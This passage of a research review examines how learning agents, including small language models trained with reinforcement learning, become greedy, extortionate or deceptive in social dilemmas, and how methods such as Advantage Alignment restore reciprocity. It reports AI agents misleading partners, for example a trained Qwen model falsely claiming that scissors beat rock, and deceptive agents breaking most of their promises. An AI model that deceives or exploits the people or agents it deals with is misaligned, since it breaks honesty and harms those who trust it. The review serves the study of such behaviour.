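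But recall cannot explain everything. Akata and colleagues relabelled the options with arbitrary letters, reordered them and changed the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, and 84.2% when meaningless strings replaced every name in it. This shows that the model can follow a strategy's logic without recognising its name, but not whether the model is inclined to use that strategy itself.

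The shared-pool experiment is better evidence of what models are inclined to do. Huynh's neutral prompt removed both the game's name and its moral language, and most models kept contributing, so their habit of splitting a burden equally is broader than a memorised answer to one puzzle. They may still have learned the habit from text, and it may not survive training that rewards acting against it.

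### Reinforcement learning on three dilemmas

Piche and colleagues tested what happens when models with these habits train together. They used four small open models: Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (8 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). Each played three dilemmas against the current version of itself, with ten rounds per game.

One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt did not name the game and called the two moves A and B. In another game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants, and if the requests exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests. Trust-and-Split uses only coins and hides the values, but lets each player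 send a message before making a request.

In Trust-and-Split, each of the ten coins is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and each player is equally likely to be the one who values them more. If that player takes all the coins, the two score 100 and 0, an average of 50. If both ask for all the coins, they get five each and score 50 and 5, an average of 27.5. When the player who values the coins less asks for all of them instead of none, that player gains 5 points and the other loses 50, but an independent learner's reward includes only its own gain of 5.

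The learning rule was a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. The researchers ran a group of complete games from the same starting conditions. For each move, they added up the discounted rewards G that the agent received from that round onwards, and subtracted the average G at the same point in the other games of the group:

A = G − (average G in the other games)

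Training makes a move more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Only the agent's own rewards count towards A. To save computing power, the team trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged.

Every model ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models' scores improved for a while and then collapsed, while Llama and Gemma scored badly at the start and went directly to greedy play. So the evidence that training removed existing cooperation is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma and for Qwen. Llama and Gemma may have had little successful cooperation to lose in the splitting games.

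In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for as much as possible of every item, including items the other player valued more. This strategy earns 82.5 points a round, while the best possible average is about 128. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their values and then both claimed all the coins, averaging exactly 27.5 points.

Two further experiments help to explain why the agents became greedy. When the researchers kept the same algorithm but rewarded both agents with their combined score, the agents averaged 49.9 in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. The greed therefore came from rewarding each agent separately, not from reinforcement learning itself. However, the cooperative agents were easily exploited, averaging only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. In the other experiment, agents also trained against past copies of themselves. They still became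 greedy in every run unless the researchers added a term called Advantage Alignment, which takes the other agent's learning into account.

### Would larger models behave differently?

These models are very small by current standards, and a frontier model might resist the same training. The payoff calculation does not depend on model size, but how a model behaves before this training could matter a great deal. If it reliably punishes defection, its copy has a reason to keep cooperating, but if it never does, its copy can gain by defecting. Llama 3.1 8B, which Jung and colleagues found very forgiving of exploitation, was one of the models that Piche's team trained. Weak reciprocity does not seem to be the whole explanation, though, because training also made Qwen 3 8B greedy, even though it distinguished clearly between generous and extortionate partners in Jung's tests.

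Even strong reciprocity can fail to sustain cooperation when agents know which round is the last. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 30 points, but cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. Once both agents learn to defect in round ten, they have a reason to defect in round nine too, because nothing they do there can affect round ten. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so cooperation can break down from the start. GPT-5.2 already defects in the final round against generous partners. But the known ending is probably not the main cause of the greed in Piche's experiments, because the team found no difference when it trained on games of random length.

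Details of the training may matter more. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Piche and colleagues set this penalty to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to a very small value in the other games, so almost nothing stopped the models from losing their earlier habits. A commercial model trained with a stronger penalty, and on many other tasks at the same time, might keep more of them. The experiment shows which behaviour the reward encourages, but it is much weaker evidence of how much a frontier model would change.

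A small model that is learning can exploit a much larger one that stays fixed. Piche's team trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model roughly 17 times as large. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to profit at the large one's expense, partly by misleading it about the rules. The same thing happened to GPT-5 nano in a single run. Both OpenAI models used low reasoning effort and might have defended themselves better with more.

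Another limitation is that all three games have two players. This is the easiest setting for reciprocity, because a player can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. In Huynh's mixed groups of six, a single member who stopped contributing in the last round often made the whole group miss its target. The smallest contributor in a group also earns the most, unless a catastrophe is certain and wipes out everybody. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that tend to copy whichever model earns more, the model that contributed least came to dominate in a population of six. In larger populations with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

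## What makes learners cooperate with one another

Agents that care only about their own rewards can still cooperate if each responds in kind to the other. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat remembers only the agent's last move, so the agent has just three steady plans to compare:

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Rewards | Discounted total | Total at γ = 0.6 |
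|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 3/(1 − γ) | 7.5 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) | 6.5 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 5/(1 − γ²) | 7.8 |

Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, steady cooperation beats permanent defection when 3 > 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ must be above 1/2. It beats alternating between defection and cooperation when 3(1 + γ) > 5, which means γ must be above 2/3. At γ = 0.6, the agent does best by defecting every other round and cooperating in between. Most experiments use a γ of 0.9 or more, so steady cooperation is the best strategy against tit-for-tat in those experiments.

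Independent learners rarely learn to cooperate, because their partners initially neither reward cooperation nor punish defection. Designers can help by changing the rewards, the learning rule or the partners.

### Changing the rewards

The most direct remedy is to reward each agent for the pair's combined score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates then earns 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent earns 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is now the better move whatever the partner does, so even an independent learner can learn to cooperate.

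But an agent with this reward also has a reason to keep cooperating with a defector, because the pair's total is higher when the defector exploits it than when both defect. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained small networks this way on a game of dividing items. The networks did well with each other but did not retaliate when selfish agents exploited them. For Split No-Comm, the language-model version of this game, Piche and colleagues wrote a simple program that leaves each item to whichever player values it more. It earned 68.3 points a round against a greedy agent, which earned 141.7. Two greedy agents get 82.5 each, so the program would have earned more by being greedy too.

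Morri and colleagues found the same weakness in an agent that never sees its partner's rewards. It estimates them from the reward it would expect in the partner's position, and adds the estimate to its own expected reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this agent earned about 0.7 points a round against a selfish learner, which earned 3.7. The researchers then added a second, hostile policy and a rule for using it. The agent tallies how much less reward the partner's moves have given it than a cooperative partner's would have. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then goes back to cooperating. With this rule the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points a round, while two selfish learners earned a total of 2.

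Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game. The pair's total was about 14 for two selfish learners, 16 for a selfish learner paired with the punishing agent, and 18 for a selfish learner paired with the agent that always cooperated. The ranges for these totals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. But the players in this game also have to divide up the work, and punishing a partner doesn't help with that.

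Another option is to make agents averse to inequality. Suppose an agent loses a fraction b of any lead it has over its partner. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 5b, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if b is above 0.4. Defecting against a defector still yields 1, compared with 0 for cooperating, so the agent has no reason to let a defector exploit it. But mutual defection remains stable, so two such agents could still get stuck there. Some designers instead reward social influence, giving an agent a bonus when its actions change what others do. This can encourage informative signals, but an agent can also influence others by misleading them.

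### Anticipating the partner's learning

Opponent shaping keeps the selfish reward but changes the learning rule so that an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the co-player learns. This line of work began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

An independent learner adjusts its weights θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its partner's weights θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step the partner is about to take to increase its own reward. That step depends partly on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the agent treats it, so the agent can steer the partner's learning by changing its own behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gains if the partner learns to cooperate, and the partner has a reason to learn this only if the agent's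 cooperation depends on it. Taking the partner's step into account therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity.

Foerster's team used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. The average rewards per round show the difference more clearly:

| Pair | Average rewards |
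|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.99 each |
| LOLA agent and independent learner | −1.28 and −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |

The LOLA agent outperforms an opposing independent learner, but the independent learner also does better than it would against another independent learner. It would do better still by switching to LOLA.

LOLA has serious practical limits. Its exact form requires an agent to know its partner's weights. In a game where two players collect coloured coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour penalises that player, LOLA agents with this knowledge picked their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the weights from the partner's behaviour. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of weights, and Piche and colleagues point out that this rules LOLA out for large language models.

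LOLA also has a conceptual problem, because it assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque's team developed a cheaper method. It takes the agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), which measures how much better than expected the move turned out, and replaces it with

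A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k.

- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the partner did better than expected.
- The sum adds up the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting most. It is positive if the agent's dealings with this partner have gone well.
- β sets the weight of the whole correction, and at β = 0 only ordinary training is left. The extra γ in front discounts the correction by one more round.

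Multiplying A₂(t) by the sum produces something close to tit-for-tat:

| | Partner does better than expected | Partner does worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Past rounds went well for the agent** | Move becomes more likely | Move becomes less likely |
| **Past rounds went badly for the agent** | Move becomes less likely | Move becomes more likely |

For example, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the only previous round was 2, the correction is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.62. Adding this to the agent's current advantage of −1 gives 0.62, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is −2.62, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than it would without the correction.

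The formula follows from assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value to it. If the partner did something that helped the agent, the agent benefits from making that action more valuable to the partner, which it can do by treating the partner well afterwards. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, LOLA's update can take a very similar form, so the two methods probably work for the same reason.

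Advantage Alignment's correction provably disappears at any equilibrium, because every action the agents use there has zero advantage. This keeps good equilibria stable, but the correction also disappears at permanent mutual defection, so Advantage Alignment has to steer agents away from defection before they settle into it.

The agents' behaviour depends heavily on the weight β. Duque's team trained seven agents in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game much like the shared apple patch. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At β = 1, agents guarded individual bushes, fired at intruders and harvested with moderate restraint. At β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the bushes in a pattern and left some apples on each. These agents earned the most together but did badly when greedy outsiders joined. The bush guards did best in those tests, with a normalised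 score of 1.63 against 0.94 for the best competing method, although the 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs.

### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen 2.5 in the three dilemmas where ordinary training had made every model greedy. In half of the games, the model played against an earlier copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned to cooperate with itself and with unconditional cooperators, and against a defector it lost little more than the first round. The two splitting games were harder. The table gives average points per round, with the score of the first agent named in each row coming first:

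| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Against a greedy agent, the Advantage Alignment agents got only slightly less reward than they would have by being greedy themselves. They also exploited agents that always cooperated. Agents that still maximise their own reward would be expected to do this, because a partner that never retaliates gives them no reason to cooperate.

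The averages hide differences between runs. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended up greedy. If those two scored at the greedy level, the other six must have averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, where the highest possible averages are about 128 and 50. In the poorly performing runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its words during play eventually stopped matching those used in training. The model's language then drifted, and its responses often broke the required format. This suggests that unstable training is at least part of the problem, though the mismatch may have followed the greedy behavior instead of causing it.

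The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three runs for each version:

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No past copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in every game. Past copies were essential in Split No-Comm but made almost no difference in Trust-and-Split. Comparing games that started from the same conditions mattered more than past copies in Trust-and-Split, probably because private values and free-form messages make rewards very noisy.

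A better test of reciprocity is whether a selfish learner can exploit it. The researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new model against them purely for its own reward. The new model learned to cooperate, although the same kind of learner had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

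Advantage Alignment is not yet a general remedy. When the team tried it on another open model, Olmo 3 7B, without retuning the settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text. If β is too large, an agent can also increase the correction by making its own results worse, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Training also requires the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards. A developer has these when training a model against copies of itself, but a company whose agent bargains with a competitor's usually would not have them.

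### Shaping can also exploit

An agent can shape a partner without seeing its rewards if it watches the partner learn for long enough. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. One copy updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five games and maximised its total reward over all five. Its prompt contained the latest moves and a running count of every outcome, so it could learn how its early moves affected the partner's later behaviour.

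Two independent learners ended up in mutual defection. A shaper, an agent that influences what its partner learns, steered its partner into outcomes the shaper could exploit, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a zero-sum game. In games where the players' interests were more closely aligned, the same method improved the results for both. An agent with this influence may therefore use it to cooperate or to take more than its share.

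A simple example shows why exploitation works on a learner. Suppose an extortionate agent always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates only 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. With the usual payoffs, a partner that always cooperates averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, while the extortionist averages 3.8. Over a long game, the partner would average only 1 point by always defecting and 1.7 by alternating between cooperation and defection. A partner that maximises its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate on these unfair terms.

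When two such extortionists meet, sooner or later both defect in the same round. After that neither ever cooperates again, so each gets 1 point a round. Either could get 1.8 by always cooperating, so each pressures the other to become more generous. If both give way, they can reach 3 points each.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained "learning-aware" agents, which observed several games in a row while their partners learned. These agents learned to extort independent learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of the extortionate agents then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed group that included independent learners, but in a group of only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against one another.

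Short-sighted, independent learners help far-sighted, learning-aware agents to cooperate. Meulemans's team explains that an agent has to see a partner change in response to its own behaviour before it can learn that reciprocity works. Independent learners visibly change from game to game, whereas learning-aware agents update too slowly for their partners to observe. Playing with independent learners therefore pushes learning-aware agents to abandon constant defection, while playing with one another pushes them to abandon extortion.

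This also helps to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates its partner's next learning steps, starting from the partner's current weights. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is hard to extort, and the two agents learn to cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the simulated partner becomes easy to extort, and both agents then try to extort each other and score badly. When Meulemans and colleagues froze a LOLA agent trained with 20 simulated steps and paired it with a new independent learner, the LOLA agent extorted the new learner.

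### Cooperation from a mixed pool of partners

Weis and colleagues showed that agents can go through the same stages with an ordinary learning rule. Their agents were small recurrent networks that processed a game's history round by round. They played half of their Prisoner's Dilemma games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which kind of partner they faced. Each fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1.

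The researchers then studied the stages separately. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify which one it was facing and adopt the best response within a single game. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort its partner, because the partner adapted to how it was treated. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents against each other. The agents pushed each other towards cooperation within each game, and their weight updates then reinforced the change.

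In this set-up, every learning agent plays both roles from Meulemans's experiment. It adapts quickly to its partner during a game, which makes it vulnerable to extortion, and its weights change slowly over many games, which allows it to learn extortion. The set-up doesn't require giving an agent its partner's weights or rewards, or designating some agents as short-sighted.

Removing the fixed strategies led the agents back to mutual defection. Telling them at the start of each game who their partner was had the same effect. They were given either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a label marking another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to test its partner and adapt, so other learners can't use its adaptation to extort it, and the pressure that leads to cooperation disappears.

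The results depended somewhat on the learning algorithm. Both a standard algorithm and a new one that plans with a learned model of the game produced cooperation in the full mixed pool. But when two extortionists trained only against each other, some runs of the standard algorithm moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection.

### What kind of variety matters

Piche's models also interacted with a variety of partners, which were their own past copies, but they still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term. One likely reason is that all the past copies came from the same training run. If the model drifts steadily towards greed, its earlier versions differ mainly in how greedy they are, and it is possible that none of them reciprocates.

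The random strategies in Weis's experiment differ in how they respond to their partners. For any given last move of its own, a strategy is as likely to be one that cooperates more after its partner cooperates as one that cooperates more after its partner defects. Cooperating is therefore the better choice against some partners but not others, and the agent has to play them to find out which. A pool of only unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors would also be varied, but defecting would be the best response to every partner in it.

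In the experiment with labelled partners, agents faced the same mix of strategies and learners but still ended up defecting, which shows that responsive partners alone are not enough. For cooperation to develop without a special learning rule, agents seem to need to play with partners that react to them in different ways and to discover those reactions during the game.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in other ways. Weis's team trained small networks for 100-round games, while Piche's trained language models for ten-round games, which leave a model much less time to test its partner and use what it learns. Weis and colleagues argue that their approach should suit large models, which already adapt to the text they are given. A direct test would be to add random fixed strategies to Piche's training pool, set β to 0, lengthen the games and see whether the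 models still become greedy.

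## When messages between agents become lies

In most of the experiments so far, agents could influence one another only through their moves. Once they can also talk, an agent may gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting, or by giving false information. But a lie benefits the liar only if another agent acts on it, so whether agents learn to lie depends on the listener as much as the speaker.

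### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube explain in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) that such messages can lead players to cooperate when their interests agree, but are not credible on their own when the speaker's interests diverge from what the message suggests.

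Suppose only the sender sees the result of a fair coin flip. The listener hears the sender's report, guesses the result, and earns 1 point if the guess is right. In a share c of rounds, the sender also wants the guess to be right, so it tells the truth. In the other rounds it wants the guess to be wrong, so it lies. The listener can't tell which kind of round it is in. It earns an average of c points a round if it believes every report and 1/2 if it ignores them all.

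At c = 0.8, the lies succeed in a fifth of rounds, but the listener still earns more by believing the sender than by guessing. At c = 0.4, believing earns only 0.4, so the listener does better to ignore the reports and guess. Lying then gains the sender nothing, because the guess matches what the sender wants half the time whatever it reports. The listener could earn 0.6 by guessing the opposite of each report, but then the sender would do better to swap its reports, and the listener would have to swap back, so the only stable outcome is that the reports carry no information.

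At c = 0.4, the sender would gain by lying less. If it lied in 45% of all rounds instead of 60%, its partner would earn 0.55 by believing it, and the sender would get the guess it wanted in 85% of rounds. But in any single round where interests conflict, lying is still the better choice, so the sender has a reason to hold back only if lying now reduces its partner's trust later. An agent that anticipates its partner's learning could therefore end up honest most of the time and lie only when it gains most.

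If this reasoning is right, deception should last only where most signals are honest or where listeners cannot adapt.

### Robots that misled each other with light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied signals that initially had no meaning. Colonies of ten simulated robots searched a three-metre-square arena for food. Food and poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food or lost one if it was at the poison. Robots could also switch on a blue light without losing points. Only eight robots fitted around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

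A small neural network with 30 weights controlled each robot. The researchers started with random weights and bred from the successful robots for 500 generations, adding mutations each time. In some colonies the ten robots were identical, and in others they were unrelated. Robots won the chance to breed either by their own score or by their colony's. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, and compared the results with colonies whose blue lights were disabled:

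| | Breeding by the colony's score | Breeding by the robot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical robots** | Light raised the colony's score | Light raised the colony's score |
| **Unrelated robots** | Light raised the colony's score | Robots signalled deceptively, and light lowered the colony's score |

In 12 of 20 runs, identical robots bred by their colony's score evolved to light up near food and approach blue light. In the other eight, the robots lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 260 compared with 197 for signalling poison, yet no run switched between the two systems in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have broken the communication.

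Unrelated robots selected on their individual scores tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs the other robots still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved before the deception. Early robots lit up at random, and because they gathered at the food, blue light was brightest there. In a separate experiment, robots forced to light up at random did evolve to approach blue light. Once this attraction existed, a robot could draw rivals away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. The deception thus depended on useful information that earlier robots had given away by accident. It seems to have weakened over time, since the attraction to blue light fell during the last 200 generations.

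Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the process more closely, again with unrelated robots selected on their individual scores. The blue light became more informative until about generation 16, as robots learned to find the food and crowd around it. Robots then began to hide the food by turning off their lights beside it, and the light became much less informative over the next 30 generations. Following the light still helped a little on average, so the robots were mainly concealing the food, whereas the 2007 paper emphasised robots that misled others by lighting up away from it.

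The concealment was never complete. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up beside the food. The pressure to stay dark therefore weakened before the information had disappeared. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Signalling and listening declined together among the robots and then levelled off, whereas the listener in the coin example stops listening abruptly when c falls below 1/2.

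The two sets of experiments support the idea that conflicting interests make signals less reliable. Breeding robots by their colony's score prevented deception even among unrelated robots, and it has much the same effect as rewarding agents for their combined score. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a later review, also links a swarm's performance to how closely each robot's interest matches the group's.

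### One message in a bargaining game

Researchers have long used bargaining to study communication between agents whose interests conflict. Early examples include *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Mike Lewis and colleagues, and *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), by Kris Cao and colleagues. Split No-Comm is based on the game in the 2018 paper. Michael Noukhovitch, who later worked with Piche, was the lead author of *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). Training on long negotiations takes a lot of compute, so Piche and colleagues limited each player in Trust-and-Split to one message per round.

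Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands together decide which player values the coins at 10 points each and which at 1. The game reveals both hands and both requests before the next round, so each player can find out whether the other lied.

Suppose a player with scissors faces a partner with rock and asks for all ten coins. If the partner also asks for all ten regardless of the message it receives, each gets five coins, and the player with scissors earns 5 points whether it lied or told the truth. If a false message persuades the partner to ask for nothing, the liar earns 10 points instead, and the partner's reward falls from 50 to 0.

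This probably explains why the greedy agents that trained against copies of themselves stayed honest about their hands. Both copies learned to demand all the coins whatever they heard, so lying could not have earned them more. They may have answered truthfully only because of their earlier training, so honest messages are not good evidence of cooperation.

Training against a frozen partner produced a different result. When GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the small Qwen model held scissors, the Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its written reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking the claim, although it almost certainly knew the rules of rock-paper-scissors. Lying about the rule may have been safer than lying about a hand, since the game reveals the hands after every round.

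The frozen model's weights could not change, and in these exchanges it also failed to use the information in its prompt, so a learner paired with it had a steady incentive to mislead it. The comparison fits the cheap-talk account well. However, Piche's team gives examples of the lies without reporting how often they occurred, so it is hard to say how much of the profit came from lying and how much from greedy requests. The partners also differed in ways other than whether they were learning.

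### Announcing one move and playing another

Other experiments test language models without further training. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a move in a one-round game, listed the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual move. They also told the models to maximise their payoff. On average, the models broke their promise in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

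The broken promises were often harmless to the group. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. Sometimes a model broke a promise in order to help the others, for instance by catching fewer fish than it had announced so that the fish stock in a shared lake would not collapse.

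These rates are weak evidence about deception. The experimenters chose the announcements, so the models never decided to make a promise, and there was no live listener to mislead. The study measures how readily a model breaks a commitment that someone else made in its name.

A follow-up removed both problems. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, and finally chose a move. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where all five ran on the same model:

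| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar: going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons: the lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must give up a reward or everyone may suffer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
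| Public Goods: contributions grow by half and everyone shares them | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets the group's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The average was lowest in Weakest Link, at about 13%. Extra effort there is wasted unless everyone else matches it, so players gain by knowing what the others will really do. This is roughly what the theory of cheap talk predicts. But no model was consistently honest or dishonest, and the differences between models in the same game were too large for the payoffs alone to explain.

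A broken announcement can also mean different things. In the Diner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a lone player who orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. The GPT agents announced cheap and ordered expensive. The Llama agents announced expensive and ordered cheap, so they cooperated and averaged 2.99 points while breaking nearly every announcement. Their false announcements did not benefit them by harming other players, so these announcements are a poor fit for the functional definition of deception.

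The GPT agents' false announcements soon stopped working too. The agents rated their trust in each other at an average of 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 5, and all of them ordered the expensive dish in every round. As in the coin example at c = 0.4, they ignored each other's announcements. The lies continued anyway, since lying carried no penalty and the models' weights never changed. The theory predicts that such lies stop bringing any benefit, so a learner has no reason to keep telling them but no strong reason to stop.

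Claude agents changed their announcements instead. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, all of them did something other than what they had announced. Only 6% did so in the second round, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. The agents kept ordering the expensive dish, but mostly announced that they would. In Public Goods, GPT and Claude agents both became more honest, but the GPT agents' payoff settled at about 5 points, which is what players get when nobody contributes, while the Claude agents' payoff rose from 5 to 6.07. Agents can therefore be honest about their plans whether they defect or cooperate.

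### Who gains when agents can talk

In groups of different models, those that rely on other models' announcements can lose heavily. Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, Llama earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Llama did worse in both groups when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements.

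The gaps lasted all ten rounds, although the agents reviewed the results and rated each other's trustworthiness after every round. Llama agents did not always do worse, though. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT agents about 1.5.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B agents with and without communication, which the experiments in mixed groups did not do. They privately instructed each agent to simply maximise its payoff (neutral), avoid exploiting others (benevolent), or try to mislead others (deceptive). Pairs then played a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma, either in silence or with one-sentence messages. Every move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, so a partner's defection might be a mistake.

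Talking helped honest pairs recover from these accidents. After both players had defected, talking raised a neutral agent's chance of cooperating again from 9% to 22%. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones, and their messages carried almost no information about their next moves. Their partners could respond by no longer cooperating. In simulations where agents with higher payoffs became more common, communication drove the deceptive agents out of the population.

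The result reversed in a four-player version of the river-cleaning game, in which each agent chooses every round between harvesting apples and cleaning. The table shows average points per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

| Group | Deceptive agent, silent | Deceptive agent, talking | Each other agent, silent | Each other agent, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
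| With three neutral agents | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

When the agents could send messages, those other than the deceptive agent cleaned more often, and the group's total rose. The deceptive agent gained more than the whole increase, so the others together ended up with less. In 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested, it had pledged to clean. Three of the four speakers were mostly honest, which is close to the conditions in which lies can survive in the coin example. The other agents also could not exclude the deceiver, because any agent that stopped cleaning would have harmed the whole group.

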